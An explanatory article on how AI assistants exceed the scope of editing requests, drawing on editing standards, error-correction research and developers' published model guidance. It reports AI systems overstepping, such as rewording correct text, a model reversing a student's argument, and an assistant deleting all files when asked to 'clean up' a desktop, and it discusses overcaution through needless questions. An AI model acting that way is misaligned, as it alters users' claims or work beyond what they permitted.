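# Keeping an AI Assistant's Edits Within What the User Asked For

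## What a copy edit is and how a language model makes one

A copy editor corrects a text's grammar, spelling, punctuation and usage before it reaches readers, but keeps the writer's argument and most of the wording. Many people now use AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude for this job. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The assistants are good at removing errors, but they also tend to change things that were not errors.

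Suppose someone writing a note about a traffic rule asks an assistant to correct a sentence. The table shows the sentence and three possible answers.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The results suggests that the new rule may reduce accident in some cities, but I do not think its worth the cost yet. |
| Minimal | The results suggest that the new rule may reduce accidents in some cities, but I do not think it's worth the cost yet. |
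| Overstepping | The results show that the new rule will reduce accidents in many cities, but I do not think it's worth the cost. |
| Reworded | The results suggest that in some cities the new rule may cut accidents, but for now I do not think it's worth the cost. |

The original has three errors ("suggests", "accident" and "its"), and all three answers correct them. The minimal version changes nothing else. The overstepping version reads just as smoothly, and a writer in a hurry could easily accept it, but it makes a bolder claim about the rule and, by dropping "yet", makes a provisional judgement sound final. These are substantive changes, meaning changes to what a text claims, how strongly it claims it, or what it includes. The reworded version keeps the claim, but the phrasing is now partly the assistant's.

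Whether the rewording is a fault depends on the request. A request's permitted scope is the kinds of change it allows and the parts of the text where it allows them. Over-editing is making changes outside that scope, even if the result reads better. If the writer wanted only the errors fixed, the reworded and overstepping versions are both over-edited, but only the overstepping one misreports the results.

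### Levels of editing

Human editors have long handled this by dividing the work into levels and choosing one before they start. Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards 2024* (2024) describes four stages. Structural editing, often called content editing, deals with organization and content and can add or cut material. Stylistic editing improves the clarity and flow of paragraphs and sentences. Copy editing covers correctness and consistency, and proofreading is a last check after layout. A proofreader who finds a clumsy sentence is supposed to leave it alone, since the standards reserve structural, stylistic and copy editing for people with authority to do them.

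People outside the editing profession use its terms loosely. According to the Australian Government Style Manual's *Editing and proofreading*, many people say "proofreading" for what editors call copyediting. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* notes that people often use "copy editing" to include stylistic and structural work as well. Someone who types "proofread this" into a chat window has probably not thought about which kind of editing they mean.

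Copyediting also has levels, which the Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide* calls light, medium and heavy. In a light copyedit, the editor fixes spelling, grammar, punctuation and incorrect usage and makes details such as hyphenation consistent, but does not smooth transitions. A medium copyedit adds tasks such as making headings parallel and flagging ambiguous statements, and the editor makes passive verbs active only if the client wants that. In a heavy copyedit, the editor cuts wordiness, moves sentences and suggests additions and deletions.

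An exercise that the editor Devan Jensen adapted from a handbook by Amy Einsohn shows one badly written paragraph, about 90 words on proofreading, edited at all three strengths. The light edit changes "insures" to "assures", corrects the spelling and punctuation, and keeps the writer's "In my personal experience, I have found". The heavy edit cuts the paragraph to 50 words and removes the first person.

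The writer had complained about "the wrong numbers for ordering merchandise". In the light edit, the editor keeps that phrase and asks the author whether "incorrect catalog numbers" would be clearer. The medium edit changes it to "incorrect catalog numbers", and the heavy edit changes it to "incorrect phone numbers". The writer probably meant one or the other. These edits come from the answer key to a teaching exercise, so a skilled person presumably made them with some care, but the claim still changed once the editor was free to rephrase.

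That licence does not extend to the claims. Under the table of levels that accompanies Jensen's exercise, even a heavy editor must bring any revision that may affect the argument to the author's attention. Editors Canada forbids altering the intended meaning at any stage, and its rule for improving sentences in a stylistic edit is to "change only what is required". A light copyedit of the traffic sentence should therefore produce the minimal version, while a heavy one might produce the reworded version. No level of copyediting allows the overstepping version unless the editor has first asked the writer.

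### Asking the author

Editors call such a question a query. Tomlinson (2024), in *What are queries, and how should an author respond?*, explains the practice to first-time authors. Copyeditors make small, uncontentious corrections themselves. They query problems they cannot resolve and changes that need the author's approval. One sample query reads "You use 'mute' here – do you mean 'moot'?" Another is about a text that mentions six variables but lists five. In a third, a proofreader has changed the date of a presidential election from 1 to 3 November and asks the author to confirm it.

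The editor in the "mute" case is almost certainly right but asks anyway, partly because the writer usually knows the subject better. The South African Professional Editors' Guild's *What does it mean when an editor raises a query* discusses a passage in which the writer says that some older dictionaries run in reverse alphabetical order. The editor doubts it, but the writer is an expert on dictionaries and may know something the editor doesn't. A confident correction can also be wrong. *Author queries for the nonfiction editor*, from ACES, an American society of editors, gives the example of "immanent", a real word that an editor who doesn't know it might "correct" to "imminent".

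Saller (2015), in *The Editor's Toughest Challenge*, states the rule as doing no harm and adds the test that an editor should be able to cite an authority for every change. The test works well on the traffic sentence. Any grammar book supports "suggest", "accidents" and "it's", but only the data could justify changing "may" to "will", and the editor hasn't seen it.

Copyeditors usually mark their edits with Track Changes in Word, according to *What is copyediting?*, a guide from CIEP, a British institute for editors. The writer can then see each change and reject it.

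### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the research field that builds and scores systems for correcting language errors, much of it with learners of English in mind. Its researchers distinguish minimal edits from fluency edits, a distinction similar to the one between light and heavy copyediting. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues collected new corrections of a standard set of 1,312 sentences under two instructions. The instruction for minimal edits was "Make the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical," and the instruction for fluency edits was to change whatever was necessary for the sentence to pass as a native speaker's.

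*Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey of the field by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022), illustrates the difference between minimal and fluency edits with a learner's sentence, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." A minimal edit gives "I want to explain to you some interesting parts of my experience." A fluency edit gives "I want to tell you about some interesting parts of my experience." The phrase "explain to you" is grammatical here, but it isn't what English speakers usually say.

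Bryant and colleagues point out that a fluency edit includes the minimal corrections, so there is no exact boundary between the two. What counts as an error also depends on the dialect and on what the writer means. Changing "dreamed" to "dreamt" may suit a British text but would be wrong in an American one. "I like the ice cream" is a mistake if the writer means ice cream in general, but correct if the writer is comparing two desserts.

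Sakaguchi and colleagues had good reason to want the field to aim for fluency. Correcting only the verb in "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance" leaves a sentence that no native speaker would write. They also found that native speakers prefer fluent sentences to ones with only the grammar repaired. But a fluency edit can change a sentence's meaning, as one did in their data. The original said, in garbled form, that a genetic disorder may or may not be hereditary and that it is sometimes hard to find out whether one has it. A crowd worker told to make it fluent changed the opening to "Genetic factors can manifest overtly as disease, or simply be carried", and went on to the difficulty of detecting "a genetic predisposition". In their fluency edits, crowd workers made about seven changes per sentence and experts made four. The experts also checked one another's work for meaning.

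Guidelines for correcting learners instead favor the smallest correction. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024) report the reason in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*. A small correction shows learners how to say properly what they were trying to say, while a rewrite lets them avoid the error without learning to fix it and may also discourage them.

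Meurers notes that annotators of learners' texts often disagree because each has assumed a different intended sentence. Defining the target as the smallest change of form leaves less room for guessing. According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the standard tests on learners' writing also encourage caution by penalizing a wrong change more heavily than a missed error.

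*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017), a collection of sentences with fluency corrections, treats a minimal edit as a change to one or two words that fixes an immediate grammatical error. An edit can therefore be short without being minimal. Changing "may" to "will" in the traffic sentence, for example, alters only one word but fixes no error.

### How a chat model edits

A chat model usually edits a text by writing the whole text again, so it has to reproduce even the words that should stay the same. A person editing with a pencil can simply leave those words alone.

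A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in the request, the writer's text and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats the process. So when "the new rule" appears unchanged in the corrected sentence, the model has generated those words again, and could have produced a different word at each point.

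Even a tiny risk of wrongly changing each word adds up over a whole text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 0.999 probability of reproducing each word that should stay, independently of the others. The chance that it reproduces 500 such words without error is about 61 percent (0.999^500), so roughly two in five texts would contain at least one unwanted change. At 0.9999 per word, the chance of no unwanted changes rises to 95 percent. Real changes are not independent, because they cluster where another wording is nearly as probable as the writer's own.

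An error is one such place, because copying the word would be wrong there. "Suggest" and "show" would both correct the faulty "suggests". If the model writes "show", it generates the rest of the sentence with that word in place, and "will" fits better after "show" than "may" does, so the unneeded change to "show" can lead the model to change "may" to "will" as well.

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token. Davis and colleagues set it to 0.1, close to the bottom of the scale, to keep their models near the original sentence. But a low temperature helps only if the writer's own word is the most probable one.

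Those probabilities come from training, which runs in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it requests paired with good answers, for instance a faulty paragraph and its correction. In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers, say the minimal and reworded versions of the traffic sentence, and picks the better one. Some methods first train a separate scoring model on those picks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips that step and adjusts the model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring model or an automatic check grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use reinforcement learning for the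 preference stage too, so the two stages overlap.

Regenerating the text was a problem well before chat assistants. Many earlier grammatical error correction (GEC) systems treated correction as translation from faulty English into good English. Napoles and colleagues gave one of them, a neural system from Cambridge, the sentence "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly." It returned "First, please let me buy something bad." The system changed the meaning of 15 sentences in a sample of 100, yet two of the researchers placed it first when they ranked the output of four systems by hand. Current models rarely distort a sentence that badly, but Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, still describe them swapping synonyms and rephrasing correct clauses when told only to correct errors.

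Other tools output only the changes. One kind, the sequence tagger, labels each word of the original as one to keep, delete, or replace in a particular way. For the traffic sentence, a tagger that worked perfectly would produce 20 "keep" labels and three corrections, and software would apply the corrections to the writer's own text. The tagger still makes a decision at every word, but "keep" leaves the word unchanged, and the tagger can't start writing a new sentence. A tagger has a finite list of possible edits, as Karpo and Chernodub note, so it misses errors whose corrections aren't on the list.

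## Deciding what the request permits

People who ask a chat model for an edit often give only a few words of instruction, and the model can reword anything they paste in. It has to infer the permitted scope from those few words. Suppose the writer of the traffic note pastes in another paragraph:

> The city councils new rule took affect in March. Accidents fell from 40 to 30 in the first six months, a drop of 30 percent. In my opinion I think this is a promising result, but six months is a short time, and it is only one city.

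"Councils" needs an apostrophe, "affect" should be "effect", and "In my opinion I think" is redundant. The numbers are also inconsistent, because a fall from 40 accidents to 30 is 25 percent, not 30. The assistant can't tell which number is wrong. The writer may have miscalculated the percentage or typed 30 accidents instead of 28.

### A procedure for reading the request

Editors' habits and the AI developers' published guidance point to roughly the same procedure.

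1. List the kinds of change the user asked for, such as spelling, wording, order or length. Add any that the user would obviously expect as part of the job. Someone who asks for better flow also wants the misspellings corrected.
2. Work out which parts of the text the request covers. If the user pastes an email with older messages underneath, the request probably covers only the new one. Quotations should keep their source's wording, misspellings included.
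3. Look for further evidence in the conversation. A user who has already rejected one rewording probably doesn't want another.
4. Fix every problem inside the scope. For each problem outside it, decide whether to leave it, mention it or ask about it.

When a writer asks only for typos to be fixed, the assistant should leave matters of taste alone and not comment on them, even if a phrase is as wordy as "In my opinion I think." It should mention a problem if the writer would be sorry to have missed it. For example, if a paragraph describes a fall from 40 to 30 as "30 percent," the assistant can leave the text as it is and add a note below the edit that the fall is 25 percent, so one of the figures may be wrong. Copy editors call this kind of note a query. The writer gets the finished edit without having to answer it first.

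Asking the user before starting work makes sense only if different answers would lead to very different edits and a wrong guess would cause the user more trouble than answering the question.

### Five common requests

The table shows how an assistant might edit the paragraph for four common requests. It should mention the percentage in each case.

| Request | A reasonable edit |
|---|---|
| "Fix the typos" | The city council's new rule took effect in March. Accidents fell from 40 to 30 in the first six months, a drop of 30 percent. In my opinion I think this is a promising result, but six months is a short time, and it is only one city. |
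| "Clean this up" | The city council's new rule took effect in March. Accidents fell from 40 to 30 in the first six months, a drop of 30 percent. I think this is a promising result, but six months is a short time, and it is only one city. |
| "Improve the flow" | The city council's new rule took effect in March, and accidents fell from 40 to 30 in the first six months, a drop of 30 percent. I think this is a promising result, but six months is a short time, and this is only one city. |
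| "Make it shorter" | The city council's new rule took effect in March, and accidents fell from 40 to 30 in the first six months. I think this is promising, but it is a short time and only one city. |

The sensible reading of "fix the typos" covers spelling, punctuation and plain grammatical errors, but not wording. Writing "affect" for "effect" is probably a wrong choice of word rather than a slip of the fingers, so it isn't strictly a typo, but hardly anyone making this request would want to keep it. Inconsistencies are harder to place. If a long report has "percent" on some pages and "%" on others, making them match could mean dozens of changes that the writer didn't expect, so the assistant should probably just mention the inconsistency once.

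"Clean this up" permits roughly a light copyedit and the removal of obvious clutter. What counts as clutter depends on the text. In an interview transcript, it is the "ums" and false starts. In something copied from a web page, it may be only the stray line breaks. Someone who has written an angry email may mean the tone. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, illustrates a misunderstood task with a similar request, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025).

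A request to improve the flow permits joining and splitting sentences, changing transitions and perhaps moving a sentence within its paragraph. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks for better flow in an essay. This user probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would go too far. Even small connecting words can change the content. If a writer mentions a rule in one sentence and a fall in accidents in the next, joining them with "as a result" reads more smoothly but adds the claim that the rule caused the fall. It's unclear whether the user would welcome reordered paragraphs, so the assistant should suggest a new order rather than impose it.

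"Make it shorter" asks for a substantive change, since cutting alters what the text includes, but it doesn't permit the assistant to change how strongly the text makes its claims. The version in the table cuts the paragraph from 48 words to 36 and keeps both of the writer's reservations. Stopping at "promising" would save another ten words but turn a cautious note into an endorsement. The table's version also removes the faulty percentage, which was the only sign of a problem with the figures, so the assistant still needs to tell the user about the error. The user hasn't said how much shorter the text should be, but if they set a limit that forces out whole points, the assistant should list what it dropped.

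"Make it better" is the vaguest of the five. Better might mean more formal in a report to the council and livelier in a blog post. Taken literally, the request would permit a complete rewrite with new arguments. A safer first answer is to correct the errors, repair the clumsy sentences, keep the claims and their order, and offer to go further. OpenAI similarly recommends that an assistant attempt a vague task and tell the user what further information would help, unless the task is too unclear or a wrong assumption would do too much harm.

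### What the developers ask of their models

Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. The essay example shows the mistake of interpreting a request too liberally.

They also tell Claude to consider the user's final goals, meaning the reasons behind the request, and give an example from programming. The user probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user named, but should "not necessarily" fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can object but should still try to do it the user's way. Claude should also respect unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language. An equivalent for prose would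 be keeping a British writer's spelling British.

Anthropic mostly gives examples like these instead of fixed rules, because it thinks judgment works better in cases nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that judgment is less predictable than rules. This matters in editing because a user who doesn't know what kinds of changes to expect has to check for every kind.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists being as helpful as possible "without overstepping" among the defaults. By October 2025, OpenAI had a more definite rule for text. When a user asks the assistant to translate, annotate or reformat a text, the assistant "should not change any aspects of the text" that the user didn't ask it to change. In a conversation, it may tell the user that other changes are warranted. OpenAI doesn't list proofreading among its examples of these tasks, but the rule easily applies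 to it.

Users can override the rule, but only explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context, while defaults at the level of this rule apply until someone explicitly overrides them. "Change whatever you like" therefore gives permission to rewrite, but a casual "have a look at this?" does not.

OpenAI has a separate rule for assistants that carry out tasks on the user's behalf, such as booking a trip. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rule to September 2025 and compare the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The assistant may not exceed that scope, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest, but it may ask to widen it. The rule could matter for editing when the assistant works directly in the user's file, because a change can overwrite the original.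 Under a companion rule, the assistant should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, which in a document could mean using tracked changes or saving a copy.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a revision dated October 29, 2026, organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. None of these is specifically about editing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a part on using earlier conversations and other context to understand what people want. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The rule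 against unrequested changes to a text has therefore probably survived in some form, though a general similarity doesn't prove that any particular rule was kept.

Both companies also tell their models to treat instructions inside a document as information, not commands. If a draft contains the note "expand this part", the assistant shouldn't expand that part unless the user asks.

All of this describes how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI says the Spec is a target as well as a description, and that its models don't yet fully match it. Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude.

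### The author's words or the author's goals

Some people would want an assistant to fix every problem it sees. The writer of the traffic note wants readers to trust it, and a wrong percentage will hurt that trust more than a missing apostrophe. Writers also can't ask for help with problems they haven't noticed. Someone writing in a second language may type "fix the typos" because they don't know what else is wrong. An assistant that fixes only the typos follows the instruction but lets that person down. Askell and colleagues give this view some support when they write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

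The argument for restraint is that the text goes out under the author's name, so the author has to answer for it. The author also usually knows things the assistant doesn't, such as what the accident records show, who will read the note and which odd phrase is deliberate. OpenAI similarly says of requests in general that the assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or what they will do with the answer. Editing too little is also easier to fix than editing too much, because the user can ask for more edits but has to find unwanted ones before undoing them. That argument is weaker if the user won't reread the text before sending it, because missed errors and unwanted changes will then both go out.

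Better models help the first side only up to a point. They will catch more wrong percentages, but the paragraph alone doesn't show whether the writer mistyped the number of accidents. When two phrasings are both correct, the choice is the writer's, however capable the model is.

OpenAI's guidance doesn't always favor restraint. In one example, a user who is fed up with being passed over for promotion asks for help writing a resignation letter. OpenAI approves of an answer that puts off the letter and reminds the user that they have been saving for a home. That may be reasonable before someone drafts a letter they could regret. It would be hard to defend if the user had pasted in a finished letter and asked the assistant to fix the typos. In that case, the assistant should return the corrected letter, and any reminder can go below it.

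An assistant can stay within the request and still serve the user's deeper goal by pointing out a problem without changing the text. The request then limits what the assistant changes, and the user's wider goals guide what it mentions.

### Suggesting instead of changing

OpenAI illustrates this compromise with a short piece of code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The user asks the assistant to add type labels, which declare what kind of value each variable holds. The code also has an unrelated bug. It starts its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers. In a chat, OpenAI wants the assistant to add the labels, leave the bug in place, and explain below the code what may be wrong and how to fix it. The assistant also changes "0" to "0.0" because the labels require a decimal number, and it reports that change.

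If a developer has asked for the code alone, perhaps to feed it straight into another program, the assistant should return it with the bug intact and no comment. OpenAI counts fixing the bug as a violation here. The compromise of suggesting a fix doesn't work in this case, because a suggestion helps only if someone will read it. A program that sends customers' reviews to a model for spelling correction and publishes the result would also publish any comments the model added. A developer who wants both the requested output and comments needs to provide a separate place for the comments.

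An assistant that makes only the requested edits can still burden the writer with too many suggestions. If it fixes six typos in an essay and adds forty suggestions about style, the writer has more work than before and can easily miss a note about a wrong percentage. It is better to mention only what the writer would regret not knowing, such as a contradiction or a doubtful fact, and to offer comments on style separately.

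Even a permitted grammar correction can require choosing between two meanings when the sentence is garbled. The assistant can choose the likelier meaning and point out the choice, or leave the sentence alone and ask the author. The more the two meanings differ, the more reason it has to ask.

A suggestion can still be wrong, but it is separate from the text, so the author can ignore it, whereas a wrong edit may be sent or published without the author noticing.

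### Doing too little and asking too much

An assistant can also be too cautious. If it corrects "councils" but leaves "affect" because that is a real word, the text still has an error and the writer now believes it is correct. A minimal edit keeps each correction small but must still correct every error the request covers. Askell and colleagues regard the risk of too much caution as being as real as the risk of harm.

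Asking needless questions is another form of caution. An assistant doesn't need to ask whether the user wants British or American spelling if the text has "colour" and "centre" throughout. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction rather than ask which Rochester the user means. If the user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the assistant should ask questions first, because a generic card would be of little use. An editing request is usually more like the Rochester case, since the assistant can find many of the answers in the text.

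Rough arithmetic with invented figures shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose a user pastes in a 200-word email and writes "fix the typos". If the obvious reading is wrong one time in twenty, and each wrong guess wastes two minutes of the user's time, guessing wastes six seconds on average, which is less time than the user would need to read and answer a question. Suppose instead that the user wants a 40-page report cut by half, and the assistant has a 40 percent chance of cutting the wrong things and wasting an hour of the user's time. Guessing wastes 24 minutes on average, so it is worth asking which parts must stay. These averages include only the mistakes that the user catches, so they understate the harm of a guess that could put a false claim into print.

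Frequent questions can also make a user's approval less reliable. In its rule for assistants that act on a user's behalf, OpenAI warns that constant requests to confirm trivial steps can train people to approve everything automatically. A writer who has clicked "yes" to thirty comma changes may click it again without reading when the next question is about the number of accidents.

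## Telling a correction from a change of substance

A reader who judges dozens of changes at once can easily miss the one that matters, so it is safer to judge them one at a time. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on why people revise, defines an edit as a single coherent insertion, deletion or substitution. In one example, a writer inserts "in 1949" into "She died from an illness." The sentence was already grammatical, so the edit corrects nothing, but it adds a claim about when she died.

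### A test for a single edit

Four questions are enough to sort most edits:

1. Was there an error in the original wording?
2. Does the edit remove it?
3. Could a smaller edit have removed it?
4. Would a reader now believe something different from what the writer evidently meant?

A correction fixes a real error with the smallest edit that works, and readers come away believing what the writer meant to tell them. If there was no error and the edit doesn't change what readers would believe, it is a rewording, which is over-editing unless the request allowed it. If the edit would lead readers to believe something other than what the writer meant, it is a substantive change, however short it is. The standard is what the writer meant, because a typing error can change the literal meaning. For example, someone who announces a "pubic meeting" meant a public one, so adding the "l" is a correction.

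Here are all the edits in the overstepping and reworded versions of the traffic sentence.

| Version | Edit | Was there an error? | Does the claim change? | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "accident" to "accidents" | Yes | No | Correction |
| Both | "its" to "it's" | Yes | No | Correction |
| Overstepping | "suggests" to "show" | Yes, but "suggest" would fix it | Yes | Correction and substantive change in one |
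| Overstepping | "may" to "will" | No | Yes | Substantive change |
| Overstepping | "some" to "many" | No | Yes | Substantive change |
| Overstepping | Deleting "yet" | No | Yes | Substantive change |
| Reworded | "suggests" to "suggest" | Yes | No | Correction |
| Reworded | Moving "in some cities" forward | No | No | Rewording |
| Reworded | "reduce" to "cut" | No | No | Rewording |
| Reworded | "yet" to "for now", earlier in the clause | No | Hardly | Rewording |

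An editor can see what a one-word change does by making it alone in the minimal version. Replacing "suggest" with "show" gives "The results show that the new rule may reduce accidents in some cities." The benefit is still only possible, but the writer now claims that the evidence establishes this possibility rather than only pointing to it. Replacing "may" with "will" turns the possibility into a forecast. Unlike the version with "may", the forecast would be wrong if every city adopted the rule and accidents didn't fall.

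Changing "some" to "many" widens the claim without changing how cautious the writer sounds. Results from two cities could support "some" but hardly "many". Deleting "yet" removes the hint that the writer might support the rule later, for instance if it became cheaper.

"Show" is probably the easiest of these to miss, because it does repair the faulty verb. To catch it, a reviewer has to ask whether a smaller edit would have repaired the verb, not only whether this one fixed something.

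### How researchers classify revisions

*Analyzing Revision*, a 1981 article by Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, contains the earliest of the 24 classifications of revisions that Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut compared in *UNIT* (2025). Faigley and Witte separated surface changes, which leave the information in a text the same, from text-base changes, which add or remove information. Surface changes include paraphrases as well as formal corrections such as spelling. They called a text-base change macrostructural if a summary of the text would have to change as a result, and microstructural otherwise.

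The summary question measures how important a change is to the whole text. Changing "some" to "many" deep in a 40-page report might not change the summary, but the same edit to a one-sentence note changes its main point. Faigley and Witte's list of formal changes also includes "modality", the grammatical category that includes "may" and "will". An annotator using the list could therefore classify changing "may" to "will" as a formal change, like a spelling correction, though one using the definition would have to ask whether the edit adds information.

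Zhang and Litman (2015), in *Annotation and Classification of Argumentative Writing Revisions*, kept the two-way division and split it into eight purposes for high-school essays. Surface changes cover organization, conventions and word usage, and text-based changes cover claims, reasoning, evidence, rebuttals and general content. Their annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.74 for every purpose, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But in the larger of their two essay collections, 896 of the 965 text-based changes were whole sentences added or deleted. These are easy to tell from spelling corrections, so the agreement is weak evidence about one-word changes.

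*ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) applies a revised scheme, which calls the two groups surface and content, to essays on self-driving cars that 86 people, mostly university students, each wrote in three drafts. To tell a grammar correction from a change of word usage, annotators asked whether the old draft contained a mistake and whether the new draft had fixed it. The paper also adds a content label called "precision" for edits that make a sentence more specific or more general by changing only a few words. One writer changed "China" to "mainland China", which looks like a touch-up but excludes some places from the claim.

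Three annotators tried the scheme on five pilot essays. When they chose only between surface and content, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for whole sentences and 0.92 for separate phrases. Kashefi and colleagues suggest that a sentence can mix several purposes while a phrase usually has one, which is a good reason to judge each edit separately. With all nine detailed labels, agreement fell to 0.65 for sentences and 0.78 for phrases. Even labels that annotators agree on can be debatable. In the published examples, a change from "rather antisocial" to "somewhat antisocial" is labelled as word usage, yet many readers would find "somewhat" the milder criticism.

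*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) presents IteraTeR, a dataset of revisions to Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts. People labelled 4,018 of the edits by intention. Fluency covers grammar, coherence covers the links between sentences, clarity covers readability, and style covers tone and preference. Edits that update or add information are labelled "meaning-changed", and they made up 22 percent of the labelled edits.

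Agreement was much lower here. Crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.36, which rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits on which the workers had no majority. Of 1,601 clarity edits, 1,023 lacked a unanimous label, and in about 60 percent of those, the dissenting label was coherence or style. Confusing these labels matters less than it seems to for deciding whether an assistant has overstepped, because all three describe rewording.

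The instructions are a bigger problem. They had annotators look first for new information that a reader couldn't infer from the original. An edit that deletes "perhaps" adds no such information, but it changes the claim. The instructions also counted the deletion of a whole sentence as "structural flow", and gave the change from "They focus" to "They exclusively focus" as an example of rephrasing with a more emotional tone. By the test above, adding "exclusively" is a substantive change, because it means they do nothing else. *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), which extended the dataset, reports that many of the original edits were in fact changes of meaning.

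The classifications also disagree about which edits change meaning. Du and colleagues treat cutting surplus words as a clarity edit that keeps the meaning, but the simplified scheme in the 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues counts removing redundancy as a meaning-changing edit. The 24 classifications in *UNIT* contain a total of 232 categories, only 58.6 percent of which have both a definition and an example. One scheme's "copy-editing" overlaps with another's "point of view change". A developer who reports that an assistant made "only copy edits" therefore needs to say whose definition applies.

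### Small words that carry the claim

Hedges are words or phrases such as "may", "perhaps" and "in this sample" that limit how strongly a writer commits to a claim. Tan and Lee (2014) point out in *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* that a paper can be rejected for overstating or understating its findings. They collected revisions because the strength of a statement is relative. It is hard to say how strong "the results suggest" is, but easy to say that "the results show" is stronger.

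Some hedges are redundant. "May possibly reduce" hedges twice, so deleting "possibly" hardly alters the claim. An assistant can also err by adding hedges. If the writer has good evidence and wrote "will", changing it to "may" misrepresents the writer's claim, just as changing a tentative "may" to "will" would.

Negation needs particular care when a sentence compares two things. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a Claude Haiku model was asked to correct a student's grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America is not ready for them. The model changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". It kept the word "not" but swapped the two sides of the comparison, which turned the student's reason for rejecting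 the cars into a reason for accepting them.

Replacing a pronoun can change a sentence's meaning when the pronoun could refer to more than one thing. In "The city told the contractor that it had missed the deadline", replacing "it" with "the contractor" clarifies the sentence if the contractor was late, but makes a false accusation if the city was. Researchers' labels for edits reflect the same uncertainty. One scheme uses a change from "them" to "your parents" to illustrate "information modification". Lan and colleagues matched that category with another scheme's label for making a reference explicit. The edit adds no information if the surrounding text establishes who "they" are, but otherwise the assistant is guessing.

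Replacing a technical or defined term with a synonym can change the meaning of a text. If a traffic note defines an accident as a collision that injures someone, changing "accidents" to "crashes" in a later sentence makes that sentence include collisions that injured no one. Editors often vary nouns to avoid repetition, which is harmless in a travel article but can create a dispute in a contract. It is safer to look for a definition before replacing any noun that recurs.

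### Wording the writer may have chosen

Some apparent errors are accurate quotations, so the assistant first needs to find out whose words they are. If a resident told the writer, "We seen fewer crashes", changing "We seen" to "We've seen" inside the quotation marks would misquote the resident. The writer can paraphrase, or add a note that the wording is the speaker's own.

Edits to dialect can change the substance of a text outside quotation marks too. In African American English, "She been married", with stress on "been", means that she married long ago and is still married. An assistant that changes it to "She was married" suggests that the marriage is over. Changing it to "She has been married for a long time" keeps the meaning but replaces the writer's dialect. That replacement is a correction only if the writer asked for standard English.

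Deliberate repetition usually affects voice more than substance. "The rule was late. The rule was expensive. The rule was wrong." makes the same three claims as "The rule was late, expensive and wrong", but with more force. Merging the sentences loses that force and corrects no error. A doubled "the the", however, is almost certainly a slip.

The hardest errors have two corrections with different meanings. In "The council has no approved the rule," adding a "w" gives "now approved" and adding a "t" gives "not approved." Both edits add one letter, so an assistant can't choose between them by looking for the smallest edit. The next sentence might show which was meant, for instance by giving the date the rule takes effect.

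### Comparing texts by embedding

People can't check every edit in thousands of texts by hand, so researchers also use software to detect changed meaning. A common method is the sentence embedding. A trained model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training places texts with similar meanings close together. Software then compares the two vectors by cosine similarity. It multiplies the vectors position by position, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths:

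cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Vectors pointing in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

A crude vector for a sentence has one position for each word in the vocabulary, holding the number of times that word occurs. The minimal version of the traffic sentence has "the" three times and 20 other words once each, so its vector's length is the square root of 9 + 20. The table compares this version with others.

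| Version compared with the minimal one | Cosine similarity | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Only "may" changed to "will" | 0.97 | Stronger |
| Only "not" and "yet" deleted | 0.96 | The verdict on cost is reversed |
| Reworded | 0.92 | Kept |
| Overstepping | 0.88 | Stronger and broader |

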